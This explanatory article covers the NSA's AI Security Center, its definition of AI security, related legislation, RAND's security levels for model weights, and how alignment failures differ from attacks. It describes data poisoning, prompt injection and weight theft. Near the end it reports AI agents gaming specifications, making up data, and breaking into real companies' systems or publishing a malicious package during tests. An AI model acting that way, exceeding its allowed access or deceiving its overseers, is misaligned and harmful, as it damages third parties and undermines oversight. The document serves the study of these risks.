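# The NSA AI Security Center's definition of AI security and its bearing on AI alignment

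## What is the NSA's AI Security Center, and what does it mean by AI security?

The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency within the US defence department. It collects foreign signals intelligence by intercepting other countries' communications and other electronic signals. It also helps to protect national security systems, the government computers and networks that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence work. Since September 2023 it has also had a unit for protecting artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC).

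The AISC works on AI security, which means protecting AI systems, and the data and development work behind them, from people who want to steal, corrupt or break them. AI alignment researchers work on a different problem: how to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. A model can be misaligned even if no outsider has tampered with it. Congress has recently begun to use "safety" and "security" together in laws about the centre, so the NSA's exact definition of AI security matters.

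A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model, which is why RAND, a US research organisation, has written a long report on protecting them. Security specialists group their goals into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody changes data or programs without authority) and availability (the system works when its users need it). American officials and legislators have applied this scheme to AI almost unchanged.

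### The founding

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command, announced the centre on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. The NSA had just finished a study of its future use of AI. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security. In *NSA AI Security Center*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted a more specific news report, which said the study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

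Nakasone's warning was largely a forecast. Foreign adversaries were quickly developing their own AI, and the NSA expected them to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied systems. As Matishak reported it, the speech described no attack that had already happened.

The NSA placed the new unit in its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence companies and other outside partners on threats from foreign states. Nakasone explained the choice by saying that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility" (Breaking Defense, *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*). According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the centre would bring together the agency's existing AI security work and develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. It would mainly serve the owners of national security systems and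 the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. Nakasone also promised to help industry more broadly understand threats to its intellectual property.

Tahira Mammen, the centre's acting chief in 2024, told Federal News Network that the work suits the NSA because its spies can learn what foreign adversaries want to do to American AI, its cybersecurity staff know the networks that need defending, and its researchers can look for countermeasures. Mammen added that there are few AI security experts anywhere, which was a reason to put the agency's own in one place.

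### The definition, phrase by phrase

Nakasone said AI security is about "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong ...". He then described it as a set of practices that protect "AI systems and lifecycles" from "digital attacks, theft and damage". The agency does not seem to have published an explanation of the three verbs in the first definition, but each fits a well-known family of attacks.

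In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to the training data so that the finished model makes the errors the attacker wants. For example, a model trained on doctored photographs might overlook one type of vehicle but still recognise every other type well. This is a failure of integrity, because the attacker has changed data without authority. The resulting fault is in the model's weights, so inspecting the surrounding network will not reveal it. Mammen told Federal News Network that defenders of national security systems have to look for both data poisoning and model poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model itself.

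An attacker can make a system *do* the wrong thing without access to its training. For example, an AI assistant that reads its owner's e-mail may obey instructions hidden in a message and forward private files to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. This attack, too, undermines integrity, in this case the integrity of the system's actions, and stealing the files also breaches confidentiality. An attacker who makes the system stall or crash undermines its availability.

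"Revealing" mostly concerns confidentiality. Models can retain pieces of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract them through repeated questioning. In model inversion, the attacker infers training data from a model's answers. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* lists model inversion, data extraction and poisoning among the dangers the NSA described in its March 2026 guidance. The model's weights are also secret, and probably the developer's most valuable secret, although a thief would more likely copy them from a server than extract them by questioning the model.

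None of the definition's verbs refers specifically to availability, but "damage" in the second sentence would cover an attack that puts a system out of action. That sentence also broadens what the NSA means to protect. An AI system's lifecycle runs from data collection through training to daily operation, so a break-in at a developer's laboratory counts even if the model there is not yet in use.

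Taken alone, the first sentence would cover a good deal of alignment research. A model that picks up a bad goal in ordinary training has learned the wrong thing, and when it acts on that goal it does the wrong thing. The second sentence rules most of this out, because attacks and theft need somebody to commit them, and only "damage" could happen by accident. Nakasone went straight on to "foreign intelligence threats" and "malicious foreign actors". The wording does not strictly require that there always be an attacker, but the speech is hard to interpret any other way.

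On its page about the centre, the NSA presents it as part of the agency's cybersecurity mission and warns of adversaries probing AI for weak points, but does not mention safety. Its officials have added little. The closest any of them has come to contrasting security with safety was in the 2024 interview, when Mammen, after mentioning malicious actors and poisoning, spoke of the need to understand a model's behaviour not only for safety "but really with a focus on security." This treats safety and security as different reasons for examining the same model, but Mammen did not say what safety covers before the interviewer moved on.

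According to the Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, told a conference in 2024 that the centre looked at AI from two perspectives: protecting intellectual property and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly". The quoted phrase is broad enough to include misuse by authorised users. The NSA's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Vinh Nguyen, appeared with Mammen on the agency's podcast that September, and the NSA's summary of the episode mentions AI security, responsible AI and AI governance as separate topics. No NSA official appears to have publicly compared AI security with alignment.

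### A new name for the same thing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The NSA now calls the center the Super Intelligence Security Center on its page. The definition did not change and still covers learning, doing and revealing.

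Under the order, "SI" covers only what US law already classes as AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The legal definition includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so it applies even to a spam filter. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and much writing on alignment is about how people could keep control of one. The name of the NSA's center is therefore no evidence that the agency has taken up that problem.

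The order applies to letters, websites, reports and other documents, but not statutes, so the laws that govern the centre still use its old name. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. In early December Giella still found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments.

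### The definition at work

The centre's publications show what it means by AI security more fully than the slogan does. The first published under its name was the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run AI systems built by others, and the NSA (2024) named owners of national security systems and defence companies as the intended readers. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists improving confidentiality, integrity and availability as its first aim.

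Much of the advice was ordinary cybersecurity. Mammen described it to Federal News Network as a first checklist that built on the NSA's earlier work on access control and "zero trust", the practice of verifying every user and device instead of assuming that anything inside the network is harmless. The AI-specific advice was that owners should know who can access the model's weights, consider using hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for holding secrets) for the most critical components, and monitor the system for anomalies.

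A customer who did all this would have a well-guarded model, but not necessarily a good one, and a buyer has limited influence over the quality of the model it receives. Mammen did call testing before deployment "paramount", and such testing could reveal bad behaviour of any origin.

In May 2025 the centre released joint guidance on securing the data that organisations use to train and operate AI (NSA, 2025). It recommends measures such as digital signatures to authenticate approved revisions, records of where each piece of data came from, and trusted infrastructure. These measures address the "learning" part of the slogan, because attackers have fewer opportunities to poison data that an organisation can trace and verify.

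The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Drift occurs when the data a system encounters in use gradually diverge from its training data. For example, a fraud-detection model may become less accurate because customers have changed their habits and it still relies on last year's patterns. Drift does not fit the definition well, because nobody has attacked the model. The centre evidently includes problems that affect a system's reliability even when no attacker causes them. Drift is still very different from misalignment, since a model can lose accuracy without pursuing any goal its makers did not want.

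A later document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), goes further. The NSA (2026) joined partner agencies in releasing it on 30 April 2026. It gives guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in other software instead of only answering questions. One heading places AI security under cyber security, in line with Nakasone's view, and another is "Behaviour risks". According to *Joint Guidance*, a notice from New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC-NZ), the document considers the agents' own behaviour as well as threats to them.

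ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* gives an example from the guidance in which an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, a standard topic in alignment research, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. The guidance also warns that agents may deceive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the guidance in August 2026 after an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, reserved places beyond the permitted dates and removed another customer from a waiting list.

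The NSA has therefore put its name to a document about failures that can happen without an attacker. It is unclear how far the document reflects the AISC's views, because the Australian agency led the work and the NSA announced it in the name of the whole agency. The headline of the 2025 release on data, by contrast, credited the centre. The centre has not changed its definition to include such failures.

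### The remit in law

Nakasone set up the AISC on the NSA's own authority. Congress gave it a legal basis fifteen months later, in the intelligence part of the annual defence act for 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* required the NSA's director to establish the centre within 90 days and gave it two specific tasks: to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", and to promote secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and defence companies.

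The section defines counter-artificial intelligence as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behaviour or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate the system, "in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one. The definition therefore covers an attacker who uses a chatbot to get into the network behind it. The task is limited mainly by the requirement that the techniques have this purpose. An engineer who probes a model to find out whether it deceives its users also extracts information about its behaviour, but falls outside the definition because the engineer is not trying to subvert anything. A model that deceives its users of its own accord also falls outside the definition, because nobody has used a technique against it.

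Congress also allows the centre to take on "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate", which could include alignment work if a director wanted it. A director may close the centre, but no earlier than three years after the act became law in December 2024. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report giving the reasons.

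A year later, the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the centre the additional task of developing guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by hostile states. The NSA's director must identify the weaknesses of advanced AI that bear on theft or sabotage, and the parts of the supply chain or development process that would speed up an adversary's AI programme if the adversary obtained them. The guidance must include strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. Section 6504 was mainly about helping government and defence users of AI, while section 6601 requires the centre to consider the companies and laboratories that make it as well.

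Under the same section, the director may collaborate with other agencies, research bodies and companies on "artificial intelligence model safety and security" while developing the anti-theft guidance, and may provide computing resources for that purpose. This permission is tied to writing the guidance, and collaboration is voluntary for everyone involved. The director can fulfil every duty in the section without examining how a model behaves when left alone. The provision could still be used to argue for an NSA role in alignment, since Congress did not define safety and computing power is expensive.

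The centre has not publicly released any document labelled as the section 6601 guidance. The NSA's list of its AI news up to June 2026 shows no such document, but the list is incomplete (it omits the April guidance on agents). The supply-chain guidance of March 2026 covers related topics, but it is unclear whether the NSA meant it as part of its response to section 6601. Congress set no deadline and allowed the director to publish at a classified level, so a few companies may already have the finished guidance.

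The Senate Intelligence Committee wants to add to the centre's duties. Section 704 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the centre offer academic and private researchers in AI security a research test-bed at subsidised rates. They could use it to test companies' proprietary models before deployment, if the companies agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers publish only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. It would also have to pass on guidance drawn from the tests, but the companies would not have to follow it.

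That guidance would cover threats to the models themselves and the ability of foreign actors to use them for hacking campaigns, weapons development or surveillance. Covering foreign misuse would extend the centre's work beyond protecting models to protecting people from harmful uses of them, but such misuse is still not misalignment. A researcher who wanted to test an unreleased model for deception would have to persuade the NSA that this was security research, a term the section leaves undefined.

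Section 701 of the bill would also have the centre run a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies that serve the defence department or the intelligence agencies. The bill lists five kinds of threat information, all involving foreign actors. The committee also barred the programme from setting standards or best practices for AI development.

The committee's vote does not make any of this law. Senator Tom Cotton reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, reported that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July. Section 704 also needs correcting. Its drafters renumbered the centre's functions as though section 6601 had never added one, and they referred the NSA to resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which Trump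 revoked in January 2025. The committee appears to have reused language from an earlier year. Meanwhile, the White House has acted separately on frontier models, the most capable in existence. Its June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns work to the NSA's director.

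## Why do safety researchers treat the theft of AI models as a catastrophic risk?

Congress asked the centre for guidance on preventing theft to keep hostile states from getting American technology. Many researchers who worry about AI catastrophes want the same protection because they expect some models to be capable of helping extremists make biological weapons, or of speeding up AI research so much that their owner gets far ahead of everyone else. If someone steals such a model, much of its developer's safety work no longer protects anyone.

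### From theft to catastrophe

Developers control their models partly through safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers and staff who close abusive accounts. A thief who runs stolen weights avoids these safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. Running the model is also cheap compared with training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from them.

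Some developers' own safety claims depend on preventing theft. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety practices, reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their most powerful models might substantially help extremists create bioweapons. To prevent this, the companies must block misuse through their own services and also stop extremists from stealing the weights. AI Lab Watch found the companies' security claims dubious where they made any.

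The argument also assumes that the thief may be hostile, or at least less careful than the developer. A criminal group might use the model for hacking, and a rival company might release it with less testing. Some thieves could be cautious, but the developer cannot choose who steals the model. The thief would also inherit any flaws in the model's goals, probably without the test results that might reveal them.

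There is better evidence that theft is permanent. Nobody can retrieve every copy of a file that strangers have shared, and RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked permanently. The reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. No catastrophe followed, but both models were far weaker than today's, so these leaks are little evidence of how much harm the theft of a more capable model would do.

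AI Lab Watch argues that if rivals can immediately steal an AI that greatly accelerates AI research, its developer cannot give safety much priority without losing the race. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest competitor and plans to spend six months of that lead on testing. If the competitor steals the model, the lead is gone, and each month of testing may put the company further behind. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish likewise warned that theft could undermine alignment work as well as lead to catastrophic misuse.

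This step is the most speculative. It requires models that greatly speed up research, a thief with enough computing power to benefit from them, and a leading company willing to use up its lead on safety work. AI Lab Watch estimates that an AI that helped a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would only triple the pace of progress, because computing power matters more than labour.

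### RAND's security levels

RAND's report gave companies and officials a common scale for discussing how well a developer protects its weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 "attack vectors", or methods that could help someone steal weights, from these interviews and published sources. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

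The 38 methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- gaining access to isolated networks or eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery or placing a spy on the staff

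Methods of stealing a model range from those within almost anyone's reach to a military takeover of the building where it is kept. At the easy end, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts scored how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic defences. For each class, the paper then describes a benchmark system with the minimum measures that would probably stop those attackers.

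| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | No number set |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | No number set |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Four |
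| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Eight |

An engineer who has permission to work with a model's weights might want to sell them. At RAND's security level SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers instead of laptops, logs sensitive actions and tracks copies. The engineer might leave a trail but could well succeed, because SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

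At SL3, fewer people have access, and they must work through software that makes copying harder. Sensitive actions may need a second person's approval, and the company runs a programme to spot insider threats. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This works because the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, for example, two terabytes would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. The company also bans personal devices near the system and occasionally tests employees' integrity.

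At Security Level 5 (SL5), the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except when the model is in production use. Everyone who enters the room where they are stored is supervised, and strict rules stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out. An engineer who wanted to steal the weights would probably need several accomplices.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed proposals, and a company that adopted every measure could not be sure they would work. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that developing and installing the necessary measures might take around five years, so supporters of SL5 want work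 to begin before any model clearly needs that much protection.

RAND did not say which models need which security level, but it advised developers to consider, among other things, whether comparable capabilities are already available elsewhere. Guarding a model does little good if anyone can download an equally capable one.

### Losses that guarding the weights does not prevent

A rival can also catch up by learning how a developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It reports that improvements in these techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An idea can leak in a conversation or a conference talk, so it is harder to contain than a model file of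 several terabytes.

The paper lists 44 attack vectors and defines another five security levels, which rely mainly on limiting how much any one person knows. The top two levels could mean vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel and communication, and some of the measures might be impossible without government help. If security is meant to preserve time for safety work, a company that protects only its weights may still lose that time.

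A competitor can also copy a model without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, is not improper in itself. AI developers use it as a cheap way to transfer skills between models, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in an issue brief.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. They also said the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

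RAND had included distillation in its 2024 list, and its SL3 benchmark limits how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. Distillers can get around that limit by spreading their requests over many accounts. Keeping the weights on an isolated network would not help either, because distillers use the service that the developer sells. The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A company that did this carelessly might also alter its answers to legitimate researchers, who sometimes send many unusual requests.

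Distillation copies a model less completely than theft does. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he also warned that distillation can remove safeguards, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. According to the September advisory, the Chinese companies greatly shortened their development times. If so, distillation is already reducing the leading developers' head start, a milder form of the effect that safety researchers fear from theft.

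### How well developers protect their models

Estimates of current security are rough. In his 2024 talk, Ladish placed most AI laboratories at SL2 or SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of companies' internal models, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 without giving a source. It also notes that some measures are closer to SL4, such as Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its network. If the estimate is correct, the companies could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined state.

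The essay also lists several lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic opened the model to a limited set of users. The group could use the model, which is less serious than obtaining its weights. According to the essay, models that companies keep for internal use are a greater concern, because they include versions without safeguards and get little outside scrutiny. It adds that such a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company, so some defences against thieves could also help contain a misaligned model.

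Developers have tied security to capability in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will manage severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that framework defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time.

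AI Lab Watch compared the security plans of three companies before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Google DeepMind recommended protection from about SL2 up to about SL4, with the highest level for AI that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI had a "High" standard, which AI Lab Watch considered too vague to check, and planned to define a "Critical" one later. Anthropic said its next standard would stop theft by states, but its existing one excluded attacks by many insiders and by state programmes that specifically targeted the company. AI Lab Watch thought it was dubious to exclude insiders, since many hackers can take over an employee's account and gain the same access. All three plans allowed the companies to do less if their competitors did less.

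Anthropic, the company that first promised to match its security to its models' capabilities, now says, in effect, that it may need outside help to do so. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of its February 2026 announcement, cites RAND's statement about SL5 as one reason a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has separate chapters for the two.

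### What the proposals ask of the NSA

Nevo set out a detailed plan for such help in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The essay argues that companies will spend too little on security because they would bear only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security when its rivals do not may fall behind.

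The plan would give the NSA two main jobs. With CISA, it would develop methods for auditing the code that AI companies depend on and share them with the companies. It would also join the CIA and US Cyber Command in leading quarterly test attacks on important AI systems, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. These agencies could imitate a powerful state much more closely than commercial testers can. The wider intelligence community would share information about threats and speed up security clearances for key people in industry. CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would develop ways to vet staff.

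Nevo assigns the code audits to the NSA's Joint Federated Assurance Center and its Cybersecurity Directorate, and does not mention the AISC. RAND's 2024 report said only that SL5 would probably require help from the "national security community".

Other researchers want similar help but do not always want the NSA in charge. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and described four options for AI:

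- The government could set and enforce standards for high-risk developers.
- It could require good security from companies that want to sell AI to federal agencies.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with the government offering intelligence, penetration testing (trial break-ins) and personnel vetting.

Government-enforced standards are expected to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden. Under that option, a new institute in the Commerce Department would be in charge, rather than the NSA.

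For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field should do first. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. The paper thanks Tahira Mammen, the AISC's acting chief in 2024, but notes that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse all of it. The AISC has evidently had some contact with these researchers, but their support for securing laboratories does not mean they endorse the centre.

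Some members of Congress wanted to give the job to the AISC. The U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a bill proposed in June of that year, would have required the NSA's director to write an "AI Security Playbook" through the centre. The director would have had to collaborate with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND well. The playbook would also have identified any security levels that would require substantial government involvement, and described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility.

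The bill sought to protect AI whose capabilities would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. Its examples included systems that match or exceed human experts in biological weapons, hacking, "model autonomy" and "self-improvement". The last two are also central to fears that people could lose control of AI, but the bill treated them only as reasons to prevent theft. It did not direct the NSA to investigate what such a model might do on its own.

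Section 6601, which the U.S. Congress enacted in December 2025, has no such list. It refers only to "advanced" AI, so it no longer directs the NSA to pay special attention to the kinds of AI that worry safety researchers most. It also omits the government facility and the bill's 270-day deadline for a final report, and it covers only hostile states, whereas the bill also covered other well-resourced thieves. The enacted text is broader than the bill in that it adds sabotage and allows voluntary work on model safety.

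### Objections

Better security might help a country win an AI race without making anyone more careful. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, for example, argues for protecting unreleased models because the United States has only a narrow lead over China. That argument would hold even if American companies used the lead to build more powerful models as fast as they could.

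Supporters can reply that slowing down is too risky for a company if its rivals can steal whatever it builds. This is a good reply for companies that want to be careful, but security will not make a reckless company cautious. SL5 would also slow development, according to AI Lab Watch, so a government that cared only about speed might not want it. Nevo tries to avoid this conflict with a plan to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them.

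Secrecy could also make safety research harder. Outside researchers already know little about the models that companies use internally, and rules that limit what each employee knows could stop even the companies' own staff from discussing a worrying result with each other. RAND responds that most people who work with a model do not need to copy its weights, so a company can let them use it through a restricted interface. That would work for researchers who test how a model answers questions, but less well for those who study its internal workings, unless the company builds an interface for that too. The Senate's proposal for a research test-bed at the NSA would help some outside researchers, but they would need the companies' consent.

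State involvement creates another problem, because a government that protects the most powerful models may end up controlling them. Ladish acknowledged that government help carries risks. Nevo's plan ends with data centres that the government would own and partnerships with private companies would run. Leaving laboratories poorly defended can also concentrate power, for instance if a dictatorship steals a model that it could not have built. The risk of government control depends on the kind of help. Sharing intelligence about hackers gives the NSA little control over a company, but housing the company's models in a government building could give the state a great deal. The 2025 bill said that its section on government involvement did not authorise any regulation, but it did not explain who would oversee the government's use of the models in such a facility.

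## Which alignment failures does this definition leave out?

The centre's definition of AI security assumes an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose a similar boundary in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defining AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They put misaligned objectives under safety, along with design flaws and bias. Security in their sense preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three goals Congress wrote into the centre's remit.

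They compare the two fields to two ways of protecting a message. A sender who worries about noise on the line can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the recipient can repeat the calculation to see whether anything has changed. But a forger can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so protecting against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and forgery need different remedies, even though they may garble the message equally.

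The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, uses "safety" more broadly. Lin and colleagues note that its 2025 edition included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including effects on jobs). Keeping a model away from terrorists would therefore count as safety work in that report, whereas Lin and colleagues would call it security.

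Misuse is hard to classify because the wrongdoer may not attack the AI at all. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and gets a useful answer has not stolen or altered anything. Tricking a filter to get that answer looks more like an attack. Lin and colleagues count intentional misuse as a security problem, but their formal definition covers only attacks on the system itself, and a plain question is not obviously one. They also treat some misuse as a safety problem, such as a patient relying on a chatbot's false medical advice.

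An employee who secretly damages a model is an ordinary adversary, but a model might also sabotage its developer's work without anyone telling it to, for instance by deliberately writing faulty code. Lin and colleagues list only people and organisations as adversaries, so they would presumably class the model's sabotage as a safety failure. The developer would still want many of the defences it uses against a disloyal employee.

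### Four cases

| Case | Is there an attacker? | Which security goal fails? | Would the centre's guidance help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Yes | Confidentiality | Yes, directly |
| Someone poisons training data to plant a hidden behaviour | Yes | Integrity | Yes, mainly before training |
| A model acquires an unintended goal in ordinary training | No | None | Little, except through testing |
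| A model harms outsiders while pursuing its assigned task | Nobody attacks the model | None for the AI system, but the outsiders' own security fails | It could limit the harm but would not correct the model |

Theft of model weights fits the definition best, and the centre's advice on controlling access to weights applies directly. A thief can steal a perfectly aligned model, so theft has no bearing on alignment until the thief starts to retrain the model.

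An attacker could poison the training data with examples that teach a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears. The finished model would be misaligned, because it would do something its developer never intended, but the centre's definition would still cover this failure. The signatures and source records that the centre recommends help less if the attacker published the poisoned examples on a website that the developer later copied, since the records would then be accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes misalignment by cause, assessing "deliberately engineered misalignment" separately from other kinds and rating the risk as low.

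A model can develop a similar fault without any tampering. On its alignment blog, OpenAI gives the example of a medical classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. A more capable model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. Signatures on the training data would not catch these faults, because they only confirm that the developer used the data it chose.

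Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how such problems can enter training. The company trained its Claude Mythos 5 model on simulated computer tasks, some of which had no available solution because of design flaws. To finish these tasks, the model sometimes guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts or made up data, and it justified this by noting that the websites were simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic did not conclude that the flawed tasks had caused the model's later misconduct, for which it found no single root cause.

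Anthropic did identify one decision that probably made things worse. It had early versions of some training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, but it left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 because it was unsure of their quality and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A security auditor would have had no reason to object, because the developer was authorised to make this choice about its own product. Testing before deployment, which the centre also recommends, might have caught the resulting problem, but Anthropic's own tests did not reveal how serious it was.

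### Claude's break-ins

The fourth case has a real example from 2026. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, and the prompts did not limit where they could look.

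Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that three models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, but it found a real company of the same name. It broke in during four runs, and it obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

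Mythos 5 found a document suggesting that its fictional target would install a Python package that did not yet exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an e-mail address to register. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a disposable e-mail service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked by that company's scanner to enter the company's live database.

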